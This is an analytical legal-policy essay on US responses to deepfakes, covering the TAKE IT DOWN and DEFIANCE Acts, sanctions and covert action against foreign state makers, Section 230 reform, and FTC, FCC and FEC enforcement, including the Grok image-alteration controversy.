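The Act defines a "digital forgery" as a computer-made intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from a real one. To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without the victim's consent and either intended or caused harm. They must also prove that the victim had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that it is not a matter of public concern. The maximum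 sentence is two years in prison. If the victim is a minor, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse sexual desire. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months in prison if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. Courts must order restitution, so a conviction might bring the nurse some money without a lawsuit.

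The Act has gaps. It doesn't cover making the video if he neither publishes it nor threatens to, and it leaves "publish" undefined. The Congressional Research Service, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), pointed out that a court might not count an email or direct message to one person, because the word ordinarily means making something generally known. At least one federal court has read publishing more broadly under a different law, but courts may resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. A fake sent only to the nurse's employer could therefore fall outside the Act even if she lost her job because of it. The definition of a forgery may also leave a gap. A man who writes "fake" across the picture could argue that no reasonable viewer would take it for real, much as the parody label took the Harris video outside Minnesota's election law.

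The first conviction came on April 7, 2026, when James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025. He sent them real and AI-generated nude images, threatened some of them with rape, and distributed fake pornographic videos of one woman to her co-workers. He also made sexual images of boys from his community. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and more than 100 web-based models.

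On September 8 a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years, but only a small part of that sentence can come from the new Act. If he faced one count of each offense, the forgery charge could add at most three years and the cyberstalking charge at most five. At least seven years must then come from the child-obscenity charge, which is based on an older law. The Act was also in force for only the last few weeks of the harassment.

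The early police response partly supports Chesney and Citron's complaint. Samantha Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that one woman told police she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Local authorities charged Strahler with misdemeanors and released him, and he kept harassing his victims. Police brought more misdemeanor charges in April but turned the case over to the FBI only in June, after more women had come forward. The police are not solely at fault, because Ohio has no law specifically about deepfakes. The new federal offense may not make such cases easy to bring either, since experts in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that prosecuting them is becoming harder.

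If prosecutors decline a case, the Act gives the victim no express right to sue. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images, but it is unsettled whether that law covers deepfakes, according to *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article from the association of state attorneys general (NAAG). The 2025 Act supports both readings. It has separate crimes for real images and forgeries, which suggests that the older law covers only real images. But it also defines a forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the older law's term.

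The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed on January 13, 2026, would settle the matter. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks lawmakers' positions, summarizes the bill's terms. A person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly ignored that fact, and labelling the image as fake would not be a defense. The victim could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, or could instead claim actual damages, including the defendant's profits. The victim would have ten years to sue.

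Several of these terms address obstacles that Chesney and Citron identified. A court could let the nurse use a pseudonym and order the former boyfriend to pay her legal fees, and she would not have to put a dollar amount on her humiliation. The bill would help much less against a maker who is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

The House has not voted on the DEFIANCE Act. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that on November 17 Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, urged the House to act. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before its December break.

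### When the maker is a foreign state

If a foreign intelligence service makes a fake video of a presidential candidate taking a bribe, US prosecutors can charge the officers responsible, but a charge means little to people who never expect to be in US custody. A charge may worry private contractors who want to travel. Chesney and Citron cite Karim Baratov, a Canadian who received a five-year sentence for his part in a hacking campaign directed by Russia's FSB security service. The United States would have to rely on military force, covert action or economic sanctions against the officers themselves.

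Military force is mainly an option during an armed conflict. If insurgents released a fake video of American soldiers burning a Quran, for example, US forces could treat it like any other enemy information operation. They could break into the makers' networks to gather intelligence or destroy the equipment, and they could capture or even attack the people involved.

The law of war limits such attacks. Soldiers may target enemy combatants whatever work they are doing, but may target civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A uniformed propaganda officer is therefore a lawful target, but a civilian video editor usually is not, because making media contributes to the fighting only indirectly. Chesney and Citron consider a possible exception for a deepfake designed to provoke immediate violence, though even then the editor might have finished work days before anyone released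 it.

Attacks on buildings raise a similar problem. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia's state television headquarters in Belgrade, killing about 16 people. A committee reviewing the campaign for the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal accepted the strike largely because the station also served military communications. It considered propaganda alone a more doubtful justification. Makers or servers in a third country are even harder to attack because that country is not a party to the war.

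Covert action does not require an armed conflict. US law defines it as government activity meant to influence events abroad without the US role being apparent or acknowledged. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. The statute requires operations to comply with the Constitution and US statutes but does not mention international law, and many people suspect the government reads this omission as permission to violate it. An agency might secretly alter a foreign service's deepfake software to make it work badly, or penalize the people in charge in some unrelated way.

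A secret penalty can fail to deter because the target may not know who imposed it or why. A spy chief whose servers break down, for example, may blame the technicians. Chesney and Citron call this obstacle "tricky (but by no means insurmountable)", and one solution is to tell the target privately. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that the US military's Cyber Command was messaging individual Russian operatives to tell them it had identified them.

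Those messages came from the military, although the United States and Russia were not at war. In August 2018 Congress had classed clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which the covert-action statute exempts. Congress also authorized the military to act in foreign cyberspace against sustained Russian, Chinese, North Korean or Iranian campaigns, including attempts to influence elections. Chesney and Citron's sharp contrast between military and covert options therefore no longer holds for cyber operations.

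### Sanctions

Sanctions are public, so the target knows who imposed them and why. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad, then issues an executive order describing the conduct to punish. The Treasury names people and organizations that fit the description, freezes any property they have in the United States, and bars Americans from doing business with them. Willfully violating the sanctions is a crime. The president cannot use IEEPA to stop the deepfake itself from circulating, because Congress has exempted the import and export of information.

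When Chesney and Citron wrote their draft, the most relevant national emergency was the one President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. His Executive Order 13694 (misprinted as 13964 in the article's main text) mainly concerned hacking. After the 2016 election, he extended it to people who tampered with, altered or misappropriated information to interfere with elections, and he used it against Russia's FSB and its military intelligence agency, the GRU. It was unclear whether the order also covered people who posted falsehoods without hacking anything.

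In March 2018 the Trump administration used the order against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had run fake American personas on social media. Another group could still argue that false posts alone were not enough, because the Treasury, in explaining its action, also said that the company had misappropriated information and illegally used Americans' personal details to open financial accounts. To remove the doubt, Chesney and Citron recommended declaring a new emergency aimed at foreign attempts to inject false information into American political debate, with no need to prove hacking.

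Chesney and Citron had most of what they wanted before the final version of their article appeared. On September 12, 2018, President Trump issued Executive Order 13848, which declared a national emergency over foreign interference in US elections. The order covers deceptive acts by a foreign government or its agents that aim to influence a federal election or undermine confidence in it, even if no hacking is involved. The published article still describes the emergencies in force in summer 2018. President Biden renewed the emergency each year, and Trump renewed it again in 2025.

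The order is narrower than the proposal. It does not apply to foreigners who act without a government behind them, and it might not reach a fake unconnected to an election, such as one about immigration. The narrower version has merits. Chesney and Citron opposed a flat ban partly because partisan officials would decide which political claims were false. They do not raise that worry about their own proposal, though declaring an emergency over false political information in general would give a president much the same power over foreign speakers and the Americans who deal with them.

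The Treasury has used Executive Order 13848 several times, first in September 2019, when it targeted three private jets and a yacht linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency. A year later it sanctioned Andrii Derkach, a Ukrainian legislator it called a Russian agent, partly for releasing edited audio recordings to discredit American officials.

The clearest deepfake case came on December 31, 2024, when the Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow. According to the Treasury, the center worked for the GRU, used generative AI to fill a network of imitation news sites, and manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. The sanctions came eight weeks after the election, so they could not protect voters from the video.

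There is little sign that the penalties deterred the center. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future linked it to a network that had created at least 200 new fake media sites since March. Earlier penalties had not stopped Prigozhin's organization either. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access, as The Washington Post reported and Trump later confirmed. This interrupted the agency's work, but by 2020 Facebook was removing accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria ran for Russians linked to the agency. In November 2022 Prigozhin said openly that he had interfered in US elections and would continue.

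The best evidence for deterrence concerns hacking. In 2021, US intelligence agencies reported that, unlike in 2016, they had not seen Russia persistently try to break into election infrastructure in 2020. Sanctions and cyber operations may have contributed to that, though nobody can say how much more Russia would have done without them. Russia may also have decided that influence campaigns were cheaper, and the same report found that President Putin had authorized one in 2020.

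All of these measures depend on finding out who made a deepfake. That may now be harder because the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force that investigated foreign influence operations in February 2025.

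## Getting platforms and advertisers to act: Section 230, company rules and federal agencies

When a deepfake's maker is anonymous or out of reach, the victim can still turn to the platform hosting the video, which can delete it. *Deep Fakes* suggests that making platforms liable may be the most efficient way to reduce the harm, and sometimes the only realistic one. The main legal obstacle is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996.

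### What Section 230 protects

Section 230(c)(1) forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of something another person posted. The victim of a defamatory video can therefore sue the user who posted it but not the site. Section 230(c)(2) protects platforms that remove offensive material in good faith. Neither part blocks federal criminal charges or intellectual-property claims, so platforms have a legal reason to answer copyright complaints but not defamation complaints. In 2018 Congress added an exception for platforms that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking.

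Congress passed Section 230 in response to a ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy had tried to filter profanity from its bulletin boards, and a trial court held that this made it a publisher, liable for defamatory comments it had missed. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wanted companies to be able to clean up their sites without taking that risk.

Chesney and Citron agree that the immunity helped the early internet grow, but they object that courts have used (c)(1) to protect companies that weren't trying to clean up their sites, including some that solicited illegal material or knowingly republished it. In *Herrick v. Grindr*, someone on the dating app Grindr impersonated Michael Herrick, shared nude images of him, claimed that he had rape fantasies and gave out his address. More than 1,000 men came to his home demanding sex. Grindr did not act on his many complaints.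 Herrick sued, arguing partly that the app's design was defective, but a district court dismissed the case under Section 230 and the Second Circuit affirmed in 2019.

This is a persuasive account of what Congress wanted, and Cox himself has said that judges drifted from the law's original purpose. The law's wording supports Chesney and Citron less, because only (c)(2) mentions good faith and (c)(1) sets no condition that Grindr failed to meet. That is a good reason to ask Congress to amend the law instead of waiting for courts to reinterpret it.

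### The "reasonable steps" amendment

Chesney and Citron would let a platform keep its (c)(1) immunity only if it showed that it had taken "reasonable steps" to ensure that people were not using its service for illegal ends. Citron had proposed something similar with Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare. If a platform lost its immunity, a plaintiff would still have to prove defamation or some other claim to win damages.

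What counts as reasonable would depend on the company and the technology. A network with millions of posts a day cannot answer every complaint within a day or two, but it may be able to block copies of material already found unlawful. As detection tools improved, platforms would have to do more. Under this standard, Grindr would probably have lost its immunity for ignoring repeated complaints about one impersonator. A site that quickly removed a fake profile but missed a later one might have kept its immunity.

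The obvious objection is that platforms would remove too much. A company unsure of the standard, and afraid of a huge jury award, might delete lawful posts or shut down. Chesney and Citron offer four safeguards:

- The amendment would expire unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, Congress would collect data on what platforms removed, how often, and how far they relied on automation.
- The law would cap damages.
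- A federal anti-SLAPP rule would deter frivolous suits meant to silence protected speech. (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation".)
- Victims would have to notify the platform and give it a fixed time to respond before they could sue.

These would limit what a platform could lose at trial but would do less to reduce the cost of reaching trial. In *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* (2019), the law professor Eric Goldman argued that much of the statute's value is procedural, because it lets platforms end weak cases early and cheaply. Whether a company took reasonable steps is often a factual question that requires documents and witnesses. A large company can pay for that, but a small forum may find it cheaper to delete whatever anyone complains about.

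### The Deepfake Liability Act

In a 2023 law review article, *How to Fix Section 230*, Citron narrowed the duty of care from all illegal activity to intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking and harassment. Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced a similarly narrow House bill, the *Deepfake Liability Act*, on December 1, 2025. Citron, who is vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), which campaigns against nonconsensual intimate images, called it "the bill that we need" in the sponsors' press release, *Auchincloss, Maloy introduce bipartisan bill carving out bots & deepfakes* (2025).

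| | Chesney and Citron's 2019 proposal | Deepfake Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Any illegal use of the platform | Cyberstalking and intimate images, real or fake |
| Condition for immunity | "Reasonable steps" | A "reasonable process" with listed minimum parts |
| Notice to the platform | Required before a victim can sue | Platform must accept removal requests, but victims need not file one before suing |
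| Expiry date and data for Congress | Yes | No |
| Caps on damages | Yes | No |
| Anti-SLAPP rule | Yes | No |
| AI-generated content | Not addressed | Using a generative model counts as creating the content |

The bill makes the duty less vague by setting minimum requirements. A platform would have to try to prevent these abuses as far as practicable, run a removal process, and take down anything a court has found unlawful. It would also have to preserve data needed for legal proceedings, which could help a victim identify the anonymous maker of a deepfake.

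The missing safeguards may not matter much for fake nudes, since few people have a legitimate reason to post one, but they matter more for cyberstalking. The bill would extend platforms' existing duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours to "content relating to cyberstalking", which could include posts that target someone without depicting them. Repeated angry posts about a landlord might cause enough distress to qualify, and the platform would have two days to decide whether they concerned a public matter and were therefore exempt. An anti-SLAPP rule would be useful in such a dispute.

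The bill also lets "the Commission" add requirements that platforms must meet to keep their immunity. The bill amends the Communications Act, where "the Commission" normally means the Federal Communications Commission, but another clause requires the Federal Trade Commission to write the regulations. Either way, a regulator would gain influence over which companies keep their immunity.

The bill's duty of care would not cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, but its clause on generative models is not limited to intimate images. Section 230 protects a platform only for content that someone else created, and the clause would treat a platform as having helped create content if it solicited or encouraged the content, or used a generative model to make it. A company whose own software produced a defamatory political video would therefore have trouble claiming immunity.

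In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) propose using product-liability law against the companies that make generative AI. They argue that users are hard to identify and usually have no money, and that Section 230 protects platforms, while AI companies profit from their products and are best placed to make them safer. A court could treat a generator as defective if it lacked safeguards against the easy, anonymous and untraceable creation of sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. Victims could seek compensation or the company's profits.

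Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues write that Chesney and Citron show that liability for users and platforms is a "dead end". This overlooks the proposed amendment, which is meant to remove the obstacle to suing platforms. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues' approach does have an advantage, because a safeguard in the generator can stop an image before anyone has to report it. It would work less well against models that people download and modify. Winning damages from an AI company also would not remove a video from a website, so victims would still need the platform to act.

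### Company rules and the 48-hour duty

Chesney and Citron thought platforms' own rules might be the most important response. The First Amendment places few limits on what private companies remove. In 2019, Twitter already banned impersonation, and Google's policy on nonconsensual pornography covered deepfakes.

Chesney and Citron wanted companies to commit to what Citron calls technological due process. Platforms should say clearly what they ban and exempt satire, parody, art and education. They should also tell users when they suppress a post and offer a meaningful chance to appeal, partly because of the liar's dividend, since an official caught on a genuine recording could report it as a deepfake and get it removed. Software could flag posts for review, but people should normally make the decision. Chesney and Citron allow an exception for identical copies of something a platform has already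 carefully judged to be fraudulent.

The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act reflects little of this advice. Under the Act as Congress passed it, if the nurse whose former boyfriend made a fake sex video finds it on a video-sharing site, she can send the site a signed request that identifies the video, says she believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and gives her contact details. The site then has 48 hours to remove the video and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

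The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces this duty, also advises platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, give each request a number, and tell the requester whether they removed the image and, if not, why. It suggests using hashes to stop the same image from reappearing.

If the site does nothing, the nurse can complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. According to an FTC video, she names the platform, says where the image is and describes what happened when she asked for its removal. One report can cover five images. The agency cannot delete the video, but it can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. She has no right to any of that money, and the Act does not let her sue the platform for missing the deadline.

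The Act gives the man who posted the video fewer procedural rights, since the site need not notify him or hear an appeal. The same procedure applies when a request is mistaken or dishonest. The Act shields a platform that removes material in good faith, based on apparent signs that it was published unlawfully, even if the material later proves lawful. NAAG points out that this encourages platforms to remove material quickly without adequate checking. The law firm ZwillGen considers it unsettled how much review a platform must do before a request obliges it to act.

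In a letter quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, a coalition objects that the criminal offense has exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern, but the removal duty does not. The EFF, a digital-rights group, expects services to rely on automated filters that often flag lawful material. In Tech Policy Press' *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns as Take It Down Act Passes*, EFF analyst Joe Mullin notes that even the copyright takedown law, which people widely abuse, has a provision against abuse. Chesney and Citron would let software block copies after a careful decision, but a platform following the Act may decide in a hurry, and hashing could then spread any mistake.

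CCRI has long campaigned for laws against such images, so its opposition to this part of the Act carries weight. It called the removal provision "highly susceptible to misuse" and likely to be counterproductive for victims, according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*. Its concerns included false complaints and selective enforcement. In a statement quoted in *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed*, CCRI said the FTC's chair had explicitly promised to punish platforms on ideological grounds. President Trump added to the worry by telling Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too," as *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) recounts.

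The Deepfake Liability Act would address some of these objections. It would exclude matters of public concern and make requesters declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are the person affected or that person's representative. But the perjury clause covers only identity, so it would not apply to someone who gave her real name and lied about having consented.

### When the platform's own tool makes the fake

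Chesney and Citron assume that one party makes a deepfake and another hosts it. xAI's chatbot Grok combined the two roles on Elon Musk's social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Techdirt reports that Musk joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, and later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". Police arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X had reported them. Several others sued xAI over the images, and by July 2026 xAI had sued one of its own users.

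Section 230 gives xAI a weak defense because the immunity does not cover content that a company helps to create, and Grok generates the altered picture. xAI can argue that the content comes from the user, who supplies the photograph and the instruction. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would not qualify for protection, though his remark was not a ruling. The generative-model clause in the Deepfake Liability Act would greatly strengthen the plaintiffs' position.

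The 48-hour duty is also a poor fit for this problem. If a woman gets one picture removed, another user can ask Grok for a new one a minute later, and it will not be an identical copy. She would have to report each picture, while a change to Grok could block them all. This is the best practical argument for Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues' approach.

### The three federal agencies

Chesney and Citron expected little from federal agencies. The FTC polices unfair or deceptive commercial practices, so it could act against a deepfake that sells something. They thought the agency would be most useful when an advertisement faked something other than a real person's words or acts, because there might then be no obvious private plaintiff. They thought Section 230, free-speech law and the agency's own mandate could hinder action against fake news. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer-protection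 bureau, doubted that the agency had jurisdiction because people who spread fake news are "trying to induce someone to believe an idea", not to buy a product.

Vladeck's doubt still applies to political deepfakes. Congress removed it for intimate images through the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which treats a platform's failure to comply with the removal duty as an unfair or deceptive practice. The Act covers even nonprofit organizations, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

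The FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty on May 19, after sending reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The next day it warned 12 "nudify" sites that they appeared to be breaking the law by offering no way to request removal. The FTC said these letters were not a formal finding of a violation. On September 23 it was still encouraging complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it does not appear to have announced a case against a platform under the Act since. It is too early to say whether CCRI was right about selective enforcement.

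The FTC had already used its older powers against Aylo, which runs Pornhub, settling claims in September 2025 that the company had done little to block child sexual abuse material. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn warned that the settlement could help accused offenders go free. If the government makes a company search users' files, defendants can argue that the search required a warrant. A duty to prevent abuse, like the one in the Deepfake Liability Act, might lead defendants to make the same argument, though that bill makes prevention a condition of immunity rather than a direct order.

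The FTC could do more about advertising. Its 2024 rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses lets it seek penalties from scammers. It proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover a cloned celebrity endorsing an investment. On September 24, 2026, it asked for comments on whether to update the rule, or act in some other way, against ad-optimization practices that may help impersonation scams. Either step could make the rules apply to companies that sell and target the ads, but so far the FTC has only asked for comments.

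The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and telephones. Chesney and Citron concluded that it had no power over what people post on social media and could do little except deter deepfakes on radio and television. They were right about social media but overlooked phone calls. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers generally need prior consent to use them. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising the caller's number, an offense whether or not the voice is AI-generated.

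The Federal Election Commission (FEC) mainly regulates campaign money. Chesney and Citron thought it might require political deepfakes to carry a disclosure, since the Supreme Court has upheld rules that make advertisers say who is behind a message. They doubted this would solve much, because a fake presented as raw footage might not count as an advertisement, and the FEC's rules did not then cover the major online platforms.

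The FEC did even less. In September 2024 it declined to write a new rule on AI in campaign advertisements and said that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mostly covers candidates and their agents who pretend to speak for an opponent, and people who raise money fraudulently, so it misses many deepfakes by outside groups. It also does not require labels on AI-made material.
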